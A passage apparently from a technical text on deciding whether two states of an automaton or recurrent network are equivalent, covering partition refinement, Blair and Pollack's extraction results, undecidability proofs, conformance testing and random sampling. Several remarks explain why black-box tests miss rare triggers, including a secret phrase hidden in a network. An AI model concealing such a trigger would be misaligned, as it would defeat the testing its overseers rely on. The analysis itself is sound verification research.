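This holds because every non-empty suffix of length at most $k+1$ is a single symbol followed by a suffix of length at most $k$. The other fact is that we can stop once $\sim_{k+1}$ is the same relation as $\sim_k$. Applying the rule again would change nothing, so all later relations are the same and $\sim_k$ is already full behavioural equivalence.

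The procedure is therefore short:

1. Put states with the same output in the same class.
2. For each state, write down its own class and the class it moves to on each symbol.
3. Split any class whose members have different entries.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no class splits.

When no class splits, any two states in the same class have the same output, and each symbol takes them to the same class. Being in the same class is then a bisimulation, so the two states are equivalent.

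For the six-state counter, which accepts in states 0 and 3, the initial classes are $A = \{0,3\}$ and $R = \{1,2,4,5\}$. The entries in the first round are:

| State | Own class | Class after reading 0 | Class after reading 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A | R |
| 3 | A | A | R |
| 1 | R | R | R |
| 4 | R | R | R |
| 2 | R | R | A |
| 5 | R | R | A |

The members of $A$ have identical entries, so $A$ stays whole. The entries for $R$ differ after a 1, so $R$ splits into $\{1,4\}$ and $\{2,5\}$. In the next round, a 1 takes both members of $\{0,3\}$ into $\{1,4\}$, both members of $\{1,4\}$ into $\{2,5\}$, and both members of $\{2,5\}$ back into $\{0,3\}$. A 0 leaves every state unchanged. No set splits in this round, so the procedure stops.

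The quotient has three states in a ring and accepts when the number of 1s is divisible by 3. The original counter also tracks whether the number of 1s is even or odd, but this never affects the output.

The same bookkeeping can produce a distinguishing suffix for any separated pair of states. We separated states 1 and 2 because the symbol 1 leads them to states that $\varepsilon$ distinguishes, so the suffix 1 distinguishes them. In general, we put the symbol that caused the split in front of a suffix that distinguishes the two next states. *Minimal Separating Sequences for All Pairs of States* gives a faster method that finds a shortest distinguishing suffix for every inequivalent pair.

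### How long a distinguishing suffix can be

Refinement also bounds the length of the suffixes needed to distinguish states. If all the states of a DFA with $n \ge 2$ states accept or all reject, they are all equivalent. Otherwise $\sim_0$ has two classes. Each round that splits a class adds at least one more, and there are at most $n$ classes, so at most $n-2$ rounds can split a class. Therefore $\sim_{n-2}$ is full equivalence, and any two inequivalent states give different outputs after some suffix of length at most $n-2$.

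The bound is 4 for the six-state counter, although suffixes of length 1 are enough. Other automata need suffixes as long as the bound. A version of an example from Berstel and colleagues has ten states in a row and accepts any string of at least nine symbols. Each state's number is the number of symbols read so far, capped at nine. Eight more symbols lead from state 0 to state 8, which rejects, and from state 1 to state 9, which accepts. After seven or fewer symbols both runs reject, and after nine or more both accept. Only suffixes of exactly eight symbols, the bound for ten states, therefore distinguish states 0 and 1.

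The bound extends to states of two automata, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ states, because we can treat them as one automaton with $n_1+n_2$ states. If the automata recognise different languages, they disagree on some string of length at most $n_1+n_2-2$.

In principle, we could decide equivalence by trying every suffix up to the bound. For 50 states and two input symbols, there are $2^{49}-1$ suffixes of length at most 48, about 563 trillion. Refinement needs at most 49 rounds, including the last one that confirms nothing splits, and each round looks up only 100 transitions. When the transition table is known, we don't need to list suffixes, because every suffix follows a path through those same transitions, and checking each transition covers all the paths.

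### Hopcroft's algorithm

With $k$ symbols and $n$ states, each of Moore's rounds takes time proportional to $kn$, so the worst case is proportional to $kn^2$. Hopcroft (1971), in *An n log n Algorithm for Minimizing States in a Finite Automaton*, reduced this to at most a constant times $kn\log n$.

Hopcroft's algorithm follows transitions backwards, using a waiting list of pairs $(W,a)$, where $W$ is a class and $a$ is a symbol. When it takes a pair off the list, it finds all states that move into $W$ on $a$ and separates them from the other states in each class. The list starts with the smaller of the two output classes, paired with each symbol. Whenever a class $P$ splits into $P'$ and $P''$, the algorithm updates the list for each symbol $b$. If $(P,b)$ is still on the list, it replaces that pair with $(P',b)$ and $(P'',b)$. Otherwise, it adds only the pair with the smaller part.

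Testing only the smaller part is enough because of the earlier splits. If they have left a class whose members all move into $P$ on $b$, then any members that do not move into $P'$ must move into $P''$, so testing $P''$ separately would not reveal any further difference.

For the six-state counter, the list starts with $\{0,3\}$. The states that move into it on a 1 are 2 and 5, so $\{1,2,4,5\}$ splits into $\{2,5\}$ and $\{1,4\}$. These are equally large, so the algorithm can add either to the list, say $\{2,5\}$. The states that move into $\{2,5\}$ on a 1 are 1 and 4, which already form a class. A 0 never splits a class, so the list is then empty and the three classes are the same as before.

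The time bound comes from the rule about smaller parts. After the algorithm processes a class containing a state $q$ with the symbol $b$, the next class containing $q$ that it adds to the list with $b$ is at most half as large. A set of 1,000 states can be halved only about ten times before one state is left. The algorithm therefore examines each transition about ten times, while Moore's method may need up to 999 rounds.

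Berstel and colleagues call Hopcroft's algorithm the most efficient one known for the general case. Groote, Martens and de Vink (2022), in *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement*, showed that no method based on splitting classes can do fundamentally better. They constructed deterministic systems with only two symbols on which every such method needs time at least proportional to $(m+n)\log n$, where $m$ is the number of transitions. A method that doesn't split classes might still be faster. Paige, Tarjan and Bonic published one in 1985 that takes linear time when there is only one input symbol. Each state then has a single possible future, which ends in a cycle, and the algorithm compares the repeating patterns of outputs along the cycles. Groote and colleagues showed that with two or more symbols, splitting methods could not beat their bound even if they were given the classes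 on the cycles in advance.

Moore's slower method often does well in practice. Bassino and colleagues proved that it needs only about $\log n$ rounds on average on random automata, and in their experiments it seemed to be faster than Hopcroft's. Automata from trained networks are not random, so these results are only a rough guide. Moore's method is also useful for studying finite evidence, because stopping it after $k$ rounds gives the exact classes of states that agree on all suffixes of length up to $k$. Hopcroft's algorithm can skip these classes. In a ten-state example from Berstel and colleagues, no run of it produces the classes for $k=1$.

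### Refining the state space of a network

The splitting rules can be applied to an infinite set of states, as long as we can tell which points move into each region of the state space. For the step-counting network, the initial regions are the states with $p=0$ and those with $p=1$. An input of 0 keeps every state in its region and an input of 1 moves it to the other, so neither region splits and refinement stops immediately with the two classes already found.

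With the tent network, the splitting never ends, because each round cuts every piece in two. The first cut is at $\tfrac12$, where the output changes. The next round adds cuts at $\tfrac14$ and $\tfrac34$, and $k$ rounds after the first cut, the interval from 0 to 1 is in $2^{k+1}$ pieces. Each piece contains the states that agree on all suffixes of length up to $k$.

Blair and Pollack (1997), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, applied this procedure to trained networks. Each network had two hidden neurons with values between −1 and 1, so every state was a point in a square. It had separate weights for the symbols 0 and 1, and 17 parameters in total, including the output weights and a trainable starting point. They trained seven networks on small sets of binary strings that Masaru Tomita had published in 1982, one set for each of seven simple regular languages. In their version, the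 set for the second language, which consists of repetitions of the string 10, contained only fifteen strings.

Blair and Pollack divided the points that the network can reach from its starting point into accepting and rejecting regions. They then repeatedly split each region according to where its points move on a 0 and on a 1. At every stage they drew a diagram with one state per region and an arrow from one region to another if at least one point moves between them. Early diagrams are usually non-deterministic, because points in the same region may move to different regions on the same symbol. Blair and Pollack proved that if a diagram is deterministic, the splitting stops and the diagram describes the network's behaviour exactly. If the network's language is not regular, the diagrams never stop growing.

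A computer cannot store arbitrary regions of a square exactly, so they replaced the square with a lattice of points and rounded every move to the nearest lattice point. This makes the state space finite, so refinement always stops, whether or not the network is regular. They therefore ran refinement at two resolutions. The network is probably regular if the final automaton has the same size on both lattices, and probably not if the automaton is much larger on the finer one. The table gives the number of states.

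| Network | Tomita's smallest DFA | 200 × 200 lattice | 500 × 500 lattice |
|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| N2 | 3 | 341 | 881 |
| N3 | 5 | 272 | 808 |
| N4, once it fitted the data | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| N4, after more training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| N5 | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| N6, once it fitted the data | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| N6, after more training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| N7 | 5 | 264 | 806 |

N6 was trained to check whether the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is divisible by 3, a task similar to the counter above. It was already classifying all its training strings correctly when the lattice analysis still found 39,200 states. It later settled into the three-state machine. N2, N3 and N7 showed no sign of becoming regular even after 10,000 passes through the training data.

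N4 was trained to reject strings with three 0s in a row. After 371 training passes it fitted the data, and the analysis gave an automaton with up to 2,564 states. One pass later, the weights had moved only 0.004 in Euclidean distance, but the splitting stopped after three steps at the four-state automaton that Tomita had found by exhaustive search. Small differences in the weights can therefore affect the result as much as small differences between states.

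N5 is the hardest case for clustering methods because its reachable points are scattered across the square without obvious groups. Refinement still produced an automaton with seven states, three more than Tomita's. Refinement separates only states that behave differently, so the seven-state automaton is minimal, and Tomita's smaller one must recognise a different language. If the seven-state automaton describes N5 accurately, then N5 and Tomita's automaton classify some string of at most nine symbols differently, although both fit the training data.

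Blair and Pollack describe the comparison of lattices as strong empirical evidence but not a proof. For N5, the coarser lattice gave three times as many states as the finer one, so rounding can create differences that are not in the network. An automaton that grows between two resolutions might also stop growing at a third. The evidence that N2's language is non-regular is that the automaton grew from 341 to 881 states and that long training did not change the result.

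Even when the splitting never ends, the early diagrams can show how the network treats some strings. If every path for a string ends in a rejecting region, the network must reject that string, however later rounds split the regions. Blair and Pollack could tell from the second diagram for N2 that the network rejects every string ending in 1. The third showed that it accepts every non-empty repetition of 10 and rejects every string ending in 110. Each result covers infinitely many strings, subject to the rounding.

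Endless splitting does not always mean that a network has learned the wrong language. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén discuss recurrent networks that learn to predict languages no DFA can process. If a network handled $a^n b^n$ correctly for every $n$, refinement would never end. Tomita's languages, however, are regular, so a network that recognizes a non-regular language instead must be wrong on some strings. Blair and Pollack suggest that such a solution may be easier for a small network to find when the data are sparse, and that larger training sets might prevent it.

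They do not claim that the method is efficient for larger networks. A lattice with 500 points along each axis has 250,000 points for two neurons and more than $10^{269}$ for a layer of 100.

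## Why no test can cover every suffix

Partition refinement determines whether two states of a known automaton are equivalent without listing any suffixes, and Blair and Pollack applied it to networks with two neurons. For larger networks, the obvious alternative is to start one copy of the network in each of the two states, feed both copies the same suffix, compare the outputs, and repeat with other suffixes. Such tests fall short of a proof for several reasons, which rest on different assumptions, so removing one obstacle can leave the others in place.

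### Too many suffixes to try

An alphabet of $V$ symbols has $V^n$ suffixes of length $n$. There are 1,024 binary suffixes of length 10, few enough to try them all. Ten tokens is roughly the length of a short sentence, and a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about $10^{47}$ suffixes of that length. At a billion suffixes per second, trying them all would take more than $10^{20}$ times the age of the universe.

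Suffixes can be of any length, so even a faster computer could not test them all. Suppose two states agree on every suffix of up to 1,000 symbols. A row of 1,003 states, built like the ten-state row in the last section, has two states that differ only on suffixes of exactly 1,001 symbols, and these tests cannot rule out that the network behaves like that row.

This obstacle arises when we can learn about the network only by running it. If we know its two maps, a single bisimulation can cover every suffix.

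### When a limit on length helps

Bassino and colleagues state that two states of an automaton with $n$ states are equivalent if they agree on all suffixes of length up to $n-2$. A tester who knew $n$ could therefore stop at that length. To apply this to a neural network, the tester needs a value for $n$.

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits. A hidden vector of 100 units at 16 bits each takes 1,600 bits, so the network has up to $2^{1600}$ states, or about $4 \times 10^{481}$. The bound therefore allows a suffix that distinguishes two states to be nearly that many symbols long, which is too long for anyone to feed in.

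We can lower the bound by counting classes instead of vectors. Merging equivalent states changes no outputs, so if a network's states fall into $c \ge 2$ classes, suffixes of length up to $c-2$ are enough to distinguish them. For the step-counting network, the empty suffix is enough. But to use this bound we need to know the number of classes, which is already much of what we are trying to find out.

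The number of classes in the task does not give a safe limit on suffix length, because the network may not have learned the task exactly. The task for Blair and Pollack's network N6 had three classes, so suffixes of at most one symbol would be enough if N6 had learned it exactly. But when N6 first fitted its training data, their analysis gave it up to 39,200 states. There are only three binary suffixes of at most one symbol, each with two possible outputs, so these tests can sort states into at most eight groups.

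If states are real numbers, there may be no bound, as in the tent network. A transformer has infinitely many possible states even at finite precision if its cache can keep growing.

### A network that simulates any computer

If the arithmetic is exact, no method of analysing the weights directly can determine, for every network, whether two states are equivalent.

Siegelmann and Sontag (1991), in *Turing Computability with Neural Nets*, showed that a recurrent network of fixed size with rational weights can simulate a Turing machine. A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a finite control unit and an unlimited tape. To fit this unlimited tape into a fixed number of neurons, they cut it where the machine is reading and turn each half into a stack, a list that the machine reads and changes only at its top (*On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, 1992).

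Each stack becomes a single number $q$, written in base 4 with the top symbol first. The digit 1 stands for a 0 on the stack and the digit 3 for a 1. The stack with 1 on top and 0 below it is therefore 0.31 in base 4, or 13/16. Each neuron applies a function $\sigma$ that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises negative numbers to 0 and lowers numbers above 1 to 1. The basic operations are then simple:

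| Operation | Formula | Result for $q = 13/16$ |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top symbol | $\sigma(4q-2)$ | 1 |
| Remove the top symbol $b$ | $4q-2b-1$ | 1/4, the stack 0 |
| Put a 0 on top | $q/4+1/4$ | 29/64, the stack 0, 1, 0 |
| Put a 1 on top | $q/4+3/4$ | 61/64, the stack 1, 1, 0 |

Because the digits 0 and 2 never appear, $q$ is at least 3/4 when the top symbol is 1 and below 1/2 when it is 0. The encoding uses base 4 to create this gap. With binary digits, the two cases could be arbitrarily close, and no single neuron of this kind could always distinguish them. Siegelmann and Sontag calculated that 1,058 neurons are enough to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program.

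One neuron in the network acts as a flag. It stays at 0 while the simulated machine is running and becomes 1 when the machine halts. To turn this into a question about equivalence, we can add a switch, a neuron that keeps whatever value it starts with, and define the output as

$$y_t = \max(0,\ \text{flag}_t + \text{switch}_t - 1).$$

For any program, two starting states can both have it loaded on the tape and differ only in the switch. The output is always 0 if the switch is at 0, but if the switch is at 1, the output changes from 0 to 1 when the program halts. The two states are equivalent exactly when the program never halts. A method that could decide equivalence for every pair of states could also decide whether any given program halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this. The number of suffixes plays no part in this result, because the network ignores the symbols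 it reads and only the length of the suffix matters.

If two states are not equivalent, a search that tries suffixes in order of length will eventually find one that distinguishes them, because a computer can calculate each rational output exactly. If the states are equivalent, the search never ends. No general formula can compute a safe stopping length from the weights and the two states, because searching up to that length would decide equivalence, which is undecidable in general.

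The same problem arises when checking an extracted automaton against its network. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020), in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every ReLU language model and every probabilistic automaton, whether the two give every string the same probability, even if the automaton has only one state. Marzouk (2020) gives the full proof in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, using an alphabet with one letter, $a$. At each step, the automaton either writes another $a$ or stops, each with probability 1/2, so the string $a^n$ has probability $1/2^{n+1}$. The network simulates a Turing machine and gives both options the same probabilities as the automaton until the machine halts, then raises the probability of another $a$ to 2/3. The network therefore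 matches the automaton exactly when the machine never halts. No algorithm can compute a distance between networks and automata in general either, because the distance is zero exactly when the two are equivalent.

Marzouk and de la Higuera also considered strings of length at most $m$. The problem is then decidable but EXP-hard, meaning that the worst-case time grows exponentially with the size of the problem's description. The description includes $m$ as a written number, so a limit of $10^{40}$ adds only 41 digits. With a one-letter alphabet, a limit of 1,000 is easy to handle because it leaves only 1,001 strings to check. The result rules out a general shortcut that handles enormous limits without a comparable amount of work.

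The halting construction may seem artificial because the network ignores its input. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a proof in which the input matters. It uses a puzzle known as Post's correspondence problem. Given two lists of binary words, the aim is to choose a sequence of positions such that the words at those positions, joined together, spell the same string in both lists. No algorithm can tell for every pair of lists whether a solution exists. Bollig's network reads a sequence of positions and computes a score $p(1-p)$, where

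$$p = \tfrac12(1 + x_1 - x_2)$$

and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are fractions whose binary digits spell the two joined strings in reverse. The score reaches its maximum of 1/4 only when the fractions are equal, and the network accepts only at that maximum. It therefore accepts some non-empty string exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so no algorithm can tell in general whether its starting state ever differs, after a non-empty suffix, from a state that always rejects.

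Both constructions need unlimited precision. Each symbol on a stack takes two binary digits, so a neuron that stores 16 binary digits has room for only eight symbols. Siegelmann and Sontag point out that whether a given neuron ever reaches 1 is undecidable for their networks but decidable for networks of threshold neurons, which have finitely many states because each neuron has only two values. Undecidability also concerns methods that must work for every network, so a particular pair of states can still have a short proof, like those for the parity networks.

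### A difference behind a combination lock

Testing can fail even on a small machine whose number of states we know. One example is a lock that opens with a secret 30-bit code. States 0 to 30 record how many bits of the code it has read correctly, and one more state is a trap that it never leaves. The correct next bit moves the lock forward one state, and a wrong bit sends it to the trap. The lock accepts only in state 30, from which any further bit also sends it to the trap. It has 32 states in total, which fit into five bits of memory.

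The lock rejects every suffix when started from the trap, but accepts exactly one, the code, when started from state 0. The code is 30 bits long, which equals $n-2$, the maximum length of a shortest distinguishing suffix in a machine of this size. A random 30-bit suffix matches the code with probability $1/2^{30}$, or about one in a billion. Even after 700 million random tries, a tester would have a slightly better than even chance of having found no difference.

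A large alphabet makes even a lock with few states hard to open. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a two-token lock needs only four states but has 2.5 billion possible codes, more than twice as many as the 30-bit lock.

A better choice of suffixes does not help in the worst case, as Angluin proved in *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988). In her version, a learner has to identify a hidden code, a binary string of length $n$, by asking about one string at a time. Suppose an opponent has not settled on a code and keeps answering "no" as long as at least two codes remain possible. Each answer rules out at most the code just tried, so the learner needs $2^n-1$ questions, which is 1,073,741,823 for 30 bits. Choosing each question in the light of earlier answers does not help, since the answers are all the same. Deciding whether state 0 and the trap are equivalent takes one more question, because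 there might be no code at all.

Computer scientists call these questions membership queries. Kruger, Garhewal and Vaandrager, in *Lower Bounds for Active Automata Learning*, credit Angluin with showing that membership queries alone are not enough to learn DFAs efficiently. Her algorithm L* is efficient because it also uses equivalence queries, in which the learner proposes an automaton and a teacher either confirms it or gives a string on which it is wrong. If the learner proposes an automaton that rejects everything, the teacher's reply reveals the lock's code.

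A trained network doesn't come with such a teacher. To answer an equivalence query, someone would have to solve the same problem we hoped to solve by testing. According to Marzouk and de la Higuera, Weiss and colleagues, who adapted L* to extract automata from recurrent networks, suggested that exact equivalence queries are "likely to be intractable". Kruger and colleagues report that users of these algorithms often replace each equivalence query with many test strings, and that for larger machines these tests usually account for most of the work.

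Combination locks may be rare, however. Kruger and colleagues observe that in practical applications, one or two symbols are often enough to distinguish any two inequivalent states. Their algorithm uses this to learn the machine without equivalence queries, provided that each pair of inequivalent states can be distinguished by some suffix of at most $h$ symbols. I would be cautious about applying this to neural networks, because the paper's benchmarks are finite-state machines and a trained network can have many more classes than its task. Someone who hid a response to a secret phrase in a network would also create a combination lock.

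The 30-bit lock is hard to open only from outside. If we know its 64 transitions, partition refinement can easily find the code by working back from the accepting state. But knowing a network's weights does not always make the search easy. Suppose a logical formula has $n$ true-or-false variables and is made up of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true or $x_4$ is false or $x_7$ is true". A network can read $n$ bits as the values of the variables, record which clauses they satisfy, and accept only if they satisfy every clause. Opening this lock then means finding an assignment that satisfies the whole formula. The weights contain the formula but not a solution. Finding one is the 3-SAT problem, which is NP-complete, and every known algorithm for it takes exponential time in the worst case.

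Marzouk and de la Higuera used 3-SAT to prove a related result about language models. It is NP-hard even to approximate the largest difference between the probabilities that a network and an automaton assign to any one string in a finite set. They note that their argument also applies to LSTMs and to networks with finite precision.

### Finite precision and finite context

The networks people actually run have finite precision, and language models also have a finite context window, the maximum number of tokens they can take into account. Marzouk and de la Higuera cite a proof by Korsky and colleagues that ReLU recurrent networks with finite precision have the same expressive power as DFAs. The halting problem is then no longer an obstacle, and equivalence is decidable in principle.

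We can check whether two states are equivalent by running two copies of the network side by side, one from each state, and recording the pair of states they are in. From each new pair, we follow every possible symbol and record the resulting pairs. If the outputs differ for some pair, the symbols that led there form a distinguishing suffix. If the search runs out of new pairs without finding a difference, the recorded pairs form a bisimulation, so the two starting states are equivalent. The search always ends because there are finitely many pairs.

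The search can be very short. In the two-neuron parity network, $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$ both lead to $(1,0)$ on a 0 and to $(0,0)$ on a 1, so after one symbol the two copies are in the same state and cannot differ from then on. Two neurons at 8 bits each have at most 65,536 states, and an ordinary computer could refine the whole state space. But 100 units at 16 bits each can have up to $2^{3200}$ pairs of states, so the guarantee that the search will end is of little practical use unless the network reaches only a few of them.

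A context window gives a much tighter limit on the suffix lengths a test must cover than the number of states does. Suppose a model computes each prediction afresh from the last $L$ tokens. If two copies start from different prefixes and read the same $L$ new tokens, nothing from either prefix remains in the window, so both copies are in the same state. If two states ever give different outputs, they do so after some suffix of fewer than $L$ tokens. This argument can fail if the software drops old tokens but keeps the cached keys and values of later ones, because the model may have used the dropped tokens to compute those keys and values.

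The shorter limit still leaves far too many suffixes to test. With a window of 100,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, we need no suffix longer than 99,999 tokens, but the number of suffixes of that length has nearly 470,000 digits. Even a window of 11 tokens leaves about $10^{47}$ suffixes of length 10.

Finite precision also changes how the network behaves. In exact arithmetic, the tent map leaves the state 2/3 unchanged, so the output is always 1. If the network stores its state to 16 binary places, each step removes one place, so every run reaches 0 within 17 steps and outputs 0 from then on. A proof that two states are equivalent at one precision therefore does not establish that they are equivalent at another, even if the weights are the same.

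## What finite evidence can show about two states

A distinguishing suffix proves that two states are inequivalent, and no later test can change that result. Both copies of the network must start from a complete internal state, which for a transformer includes the whole cache. On hardware whose rounding varies between runs, the tester should also run each state twice to check that the hardware did not cause the difference.

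The same suffix also shows that other pairs of states are inequivalent. If 0110 distinguishes two states, then 110 distinguishes the states they reach after 0, 10 distinguishes the states they reach after 01, and so on. Any third state must differ from at least one of the original two in its output after 0110, so it is not equivalent to both.

Differences in output also give a lower bound on the number of classes. Suppose we try the same list of suffixes on 20 states and no two give the same list of outputs. The network then has at least 20 classes, and any automaton that reproduces its behaviour needs at least 20 states. If the task can be done with fewer states, this finite experiment proves that the network is more complicated than its task.

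### Agreement up to a fixed length

Two states are $k$-equivalent if they agree on every suffix of length up to $k$. Without further assumptions, testing those suffixes cannot establish more than $k$-equivalence. For binary input and $k=10$, there are 2,047 suffixes to test.

The guarantee weakens with each symbol the network reads. If two states are $k$-equivalent, then after the same input symbol we know only that the new states are $(k-1)$-equivalent, and after the same $k$ symbols we know only that their current outputs agree. So if we build an automaton by merging $k$-equivalent states, its outputs are guaranteed to be correct for only $k$ more symbols after a run first reaches a merged state.

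Two states may still differ on longer suffixes even when lengthening the suffixes has stopped revealing anything new. States 0 and 1 in the row of ten states, for example, differ only at length 8, so a test that stopped this way would miss the difference. Moore's refinement can stop when longer suffixes reveal nothing new because it compares the classes of all the states at once.

Programs that learn automata from fixed records must rely on this limited kind of agreement. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) describes a general version of such a program for AALpy, a software library that researchers have also used on neural networks. The program starts with a tree that has one state for each prefix in the data, then merges pairs of states. When it merges two states, it must also merge the states they lead to on the same symbol and output, and it rejects the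 original merge if this produces a conflict. If no continuation appears in the data after both of two prefixes, no conflict can arise, however differently the system would behave after them. One of the library's methods, Evidence Driven State Merging, therefore gives priority to merges that required many comparisons.

### When the number of states is bounded

If we know an upper limit on the number of classes of equivalent states, we can prove two states equivalent by checking that they give the same outputs for every suffix up to a length set by that limit. This is rarely practical, since with 50 classes and two input symbols there are about 563 trillion suffixes to try. We can check equivalence far more efficiently if we already have a conjecture about which automaton the network implements.

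Engineers call this problem conformance testing. They have a description of a machine and want to know whether a black box behaves as described. In 1973, M. P. Vasilevskii published a paper on diagnosing faults in automata. *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* (Chow, 1978) gave the procedure now known as the W-method. There, the known automaton is a software design, and the unknown machine is the correct version that the designers should have produced. For a neural network, the known automaton is our conjecture, and the unknown machine is the network.

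Let the conjectured automaton be minimal with $n$ states, and suppose the network has at most $m \ge n$ classes. We need two sets of strings:

- $P$ contains a string that leads to each state of the automaton, and each of those strings followed by each symbol;
- $W$ contains the empty suffix and enough others to distinguish every pair of the automaton's states.

To allow for $m-n$ extra states, we also put up to $m-n$ arbitrary symbols in front of the suffixes in $W$:

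$$Z = W \cup \Sigma W \cup \dots \cup \Sigma^{m-n} W.$$

Each test is a string in $P$ followed by a string in $Z$. If the network and the automaton agree on every such test, they agree on every string. The states $h(u)$ and $h(v)$ are then equivalent exactly when $u$ and $v$ lead to the same state of the automaton.

Chow's proof uses the same counting argument as partition refinement. The network has to reproduce the automaton's $n$ different output patterns on $W$, so $W$ sorts the network's classes into at least $n$ groups. As long as some group contains two classes, allowing one more symbol in front of the suffixes splits at least one group. After $m-n$ extra symbols there are $m$ groups, so each class is alone in its group and its outputs on $Z$ identify it. The strings in $P$ cover every transition of the automaton, and the outputs on $Z$ show that the network moves to the corresponding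 class each time.

For the automaton that accepts when the number of 1s is divisible by 3, the strings $\varepsilon$, 1 and 11 lead to its three states, so $P = \{\varepsilon, 0, 1, 10, 11, 110, 111\}$. The set $W = \{\varepsilon, 1\}$ distinguishes the states. If the network has at most three classes, $Z = W$, and removing duplicates leaves eleven strings to test, none longer than four symbols. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) extends the W-method to other types of automata and confirms that the general theory reduces to the original method for DFAs.

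For a conjecture with 50 states over two symbols, $P$ needs 101 strings and $W$ needs at most 49. If the network has no extra classes, fewer than 5,000 tests are enough to determine which reachable states are equivalent, whereas testing all 563 trillion suffixes would determine this for only one pair.

Allowing for ten extra states multiplies the number of tests by up to 2,047, to about ten million. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each extra state multiplies the number of tests by about 50,000. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* (2024) points out that a single additional true-or-false variable in the black box can double its number of states. But the method counts classes of equivalent states, and states that differ only in a bit that never affects an output are equivalent, so storing such a bit doesn't add to the count.

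For Blair and Pollack's networks, the number of tests needed depends heavily on the bound. If N5 had only three more states than Tomita's automaton, an allowance of three extra states would have been enough to reveal the difference. For N2, the state count on the finer lattice would require an allowance of 878, which multiplies the number of tests by about $10^{264}$.

Chow leaves the choice of $m$ to human judgment. He tried the method by hand on three software designs and assumed each time that the correct version had as many states as the design. For a graphics command language with seven states and 18 inputs, he needed about 400 test sequences and found eight errors. For part of a process control system with five states, he used 48 sequences and found an error that tests covering every transition, or every two consecutive transitions, could have missed. The assumption is reasonable for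 software whose designers intended a particular set of states, but nobody designs the states of a trained network.

Later researchers have looked for assumptions that are easier to accept than a limit on the total number of states. *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* considers machines in which every state lies within $k$ symbols of a state that a fixed set of strings can reach. The number of extra states in such machines can grow exponentially with $k$, and several existing test methods still work for them. The new assumption can also exclude small machines, as *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* shows with a four-state example. It excludes a combination lock unless $k$ is at least the length of the code.

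### Random suffixes

Random testing needs no bound on the number of states, but what it establishes is weaker. Choose a probability distribution $D$ over suffixes, draw $m$ suffixes independently, and suppose that the two states agree on all of them. Let $p$ be the probability that a suffix from $D$ distinguishes the states. If $p$ is at least $\epsilon$, the chance of seeing no difference is at most

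$$(1-\epsilon)^m \le e^{-\epsilon m}.$$

The right-hand side is at most $\delta$ when

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

After that many agreements, we can say with confidence $1-\delta$ that $p$ is below $\epsilon$. For $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 299.6, so 300 suffixes are enough. The bound does not depend on the network's size, the alphabet or the length of the suffixes, so 300 would also be enough for a language model.

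The 95% confidence level means that if at least 1% of suffixes from $D$ distinguished the states, at most 5% of samples of this size would contain none of those suffixes. It is not the probability that the states are equivalent, however large the sample.

Testing many pairs requires a larger sample. Fifty states form 1,225 pairs. To make the same statement about all of them at once, we can divide the 5% among the pairs, which raises the number of suffixes from 300 to 1,011. We can use the same suffixes for every pair.

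The choice of $D$ matters much more. The modified step-counting network outputs the parity of the first ten bits and 0 after that. The suffixes that distinguish its states after $\varepsilon$ and after 11 have nine or ten symbols and an odd number of 1s. If we pick a length between 0 and 10 at random and then pick the bits at random, one suffix in eleven distinguishes the states, and 100 suffixes would miss the difference less than once in 10,000 attempts. If the length ranges from 0 to 99 instead, only one suffix in 100 distinguishes them, and 300 suffixes miss the difference about 5% of the time. If the length ranges from 0 to 8, no sample will find the difference, however large it is.

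Even with a sensible distribution $D$, sampling reveals little about rare suffixes, such as the code of the combination lock. If someone else chooses the suffix, its probability under $D$ no longer matters. Anyone who knows a secret phrase can type it, even if it never appears in a million samples of ordinary text. The bound limits how often the two states would differ on inputs like the ones we sampled, which is useful if the network will only read such inputs.

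### Suffixes chosen by a learner

We can use the differences found so far to choose which suffixes to try next, instead of drawing them at random. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) introduced the L* algorithm, which learns an automaton this way from a teacher's answers to membership and equivalence queries.

L* records the answers in a table with a row for each prefix and a column for each suffix. Each entry is the answer for the prefix followed by the suffix. Two different rows prove that their prefixes are inequivalent. L* provisionally treats prefixes with equal rows as one state. The main part of the table has one prefix for each state found so far, and a second part extends each of those prefixes by each symbol. If an extension's row does not occur in the main part, L* moves the extension to the main part as a new state. When no such row is left,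 every transition leads to a known state and L* can propose an automaton.

For the language of strings in which the number of 1s is divisible by 3, L* starts with the prefix $\varepsilon$ and the single column $\varepsilon$. The teacher accepts $\varepsilon$ and 0 but rejects 1, so 1 becomes a second state. The teacher also rejects its extensions 10 and 11, so their rows match the row for 1. The proposed automaton has two states and accepts only strings without 1s. The teacher returns the counterexample 111, which is in the language but is rejected by the automaton.

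The mistake was to assume that 11 and 1 lead to the same state. L* can find it by replacing longer and longer prefixes of the counterexample, 111, with the string that represents the state the automaton reaches after each prefix. Replacing the first symbol changes nothing, because 1 represents itself. After two symbols the automaton is again in the state represented by 1, so L* replaces 11 with 1. This gives the string 11, which is not in the language, although 111 is. The remaining suffix, 1, therefore distinguishes 11 from 1, and L* adds it as a column.

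| Prefix | Column $\varepsilon$ | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | accept | reject |
| 1 | reject | reject |
| 11 | reject | accept |
| 0 | accept | reject |
| 10 | reject | reject |
| 110 | reject | accept |
| 111 | accept | reject |

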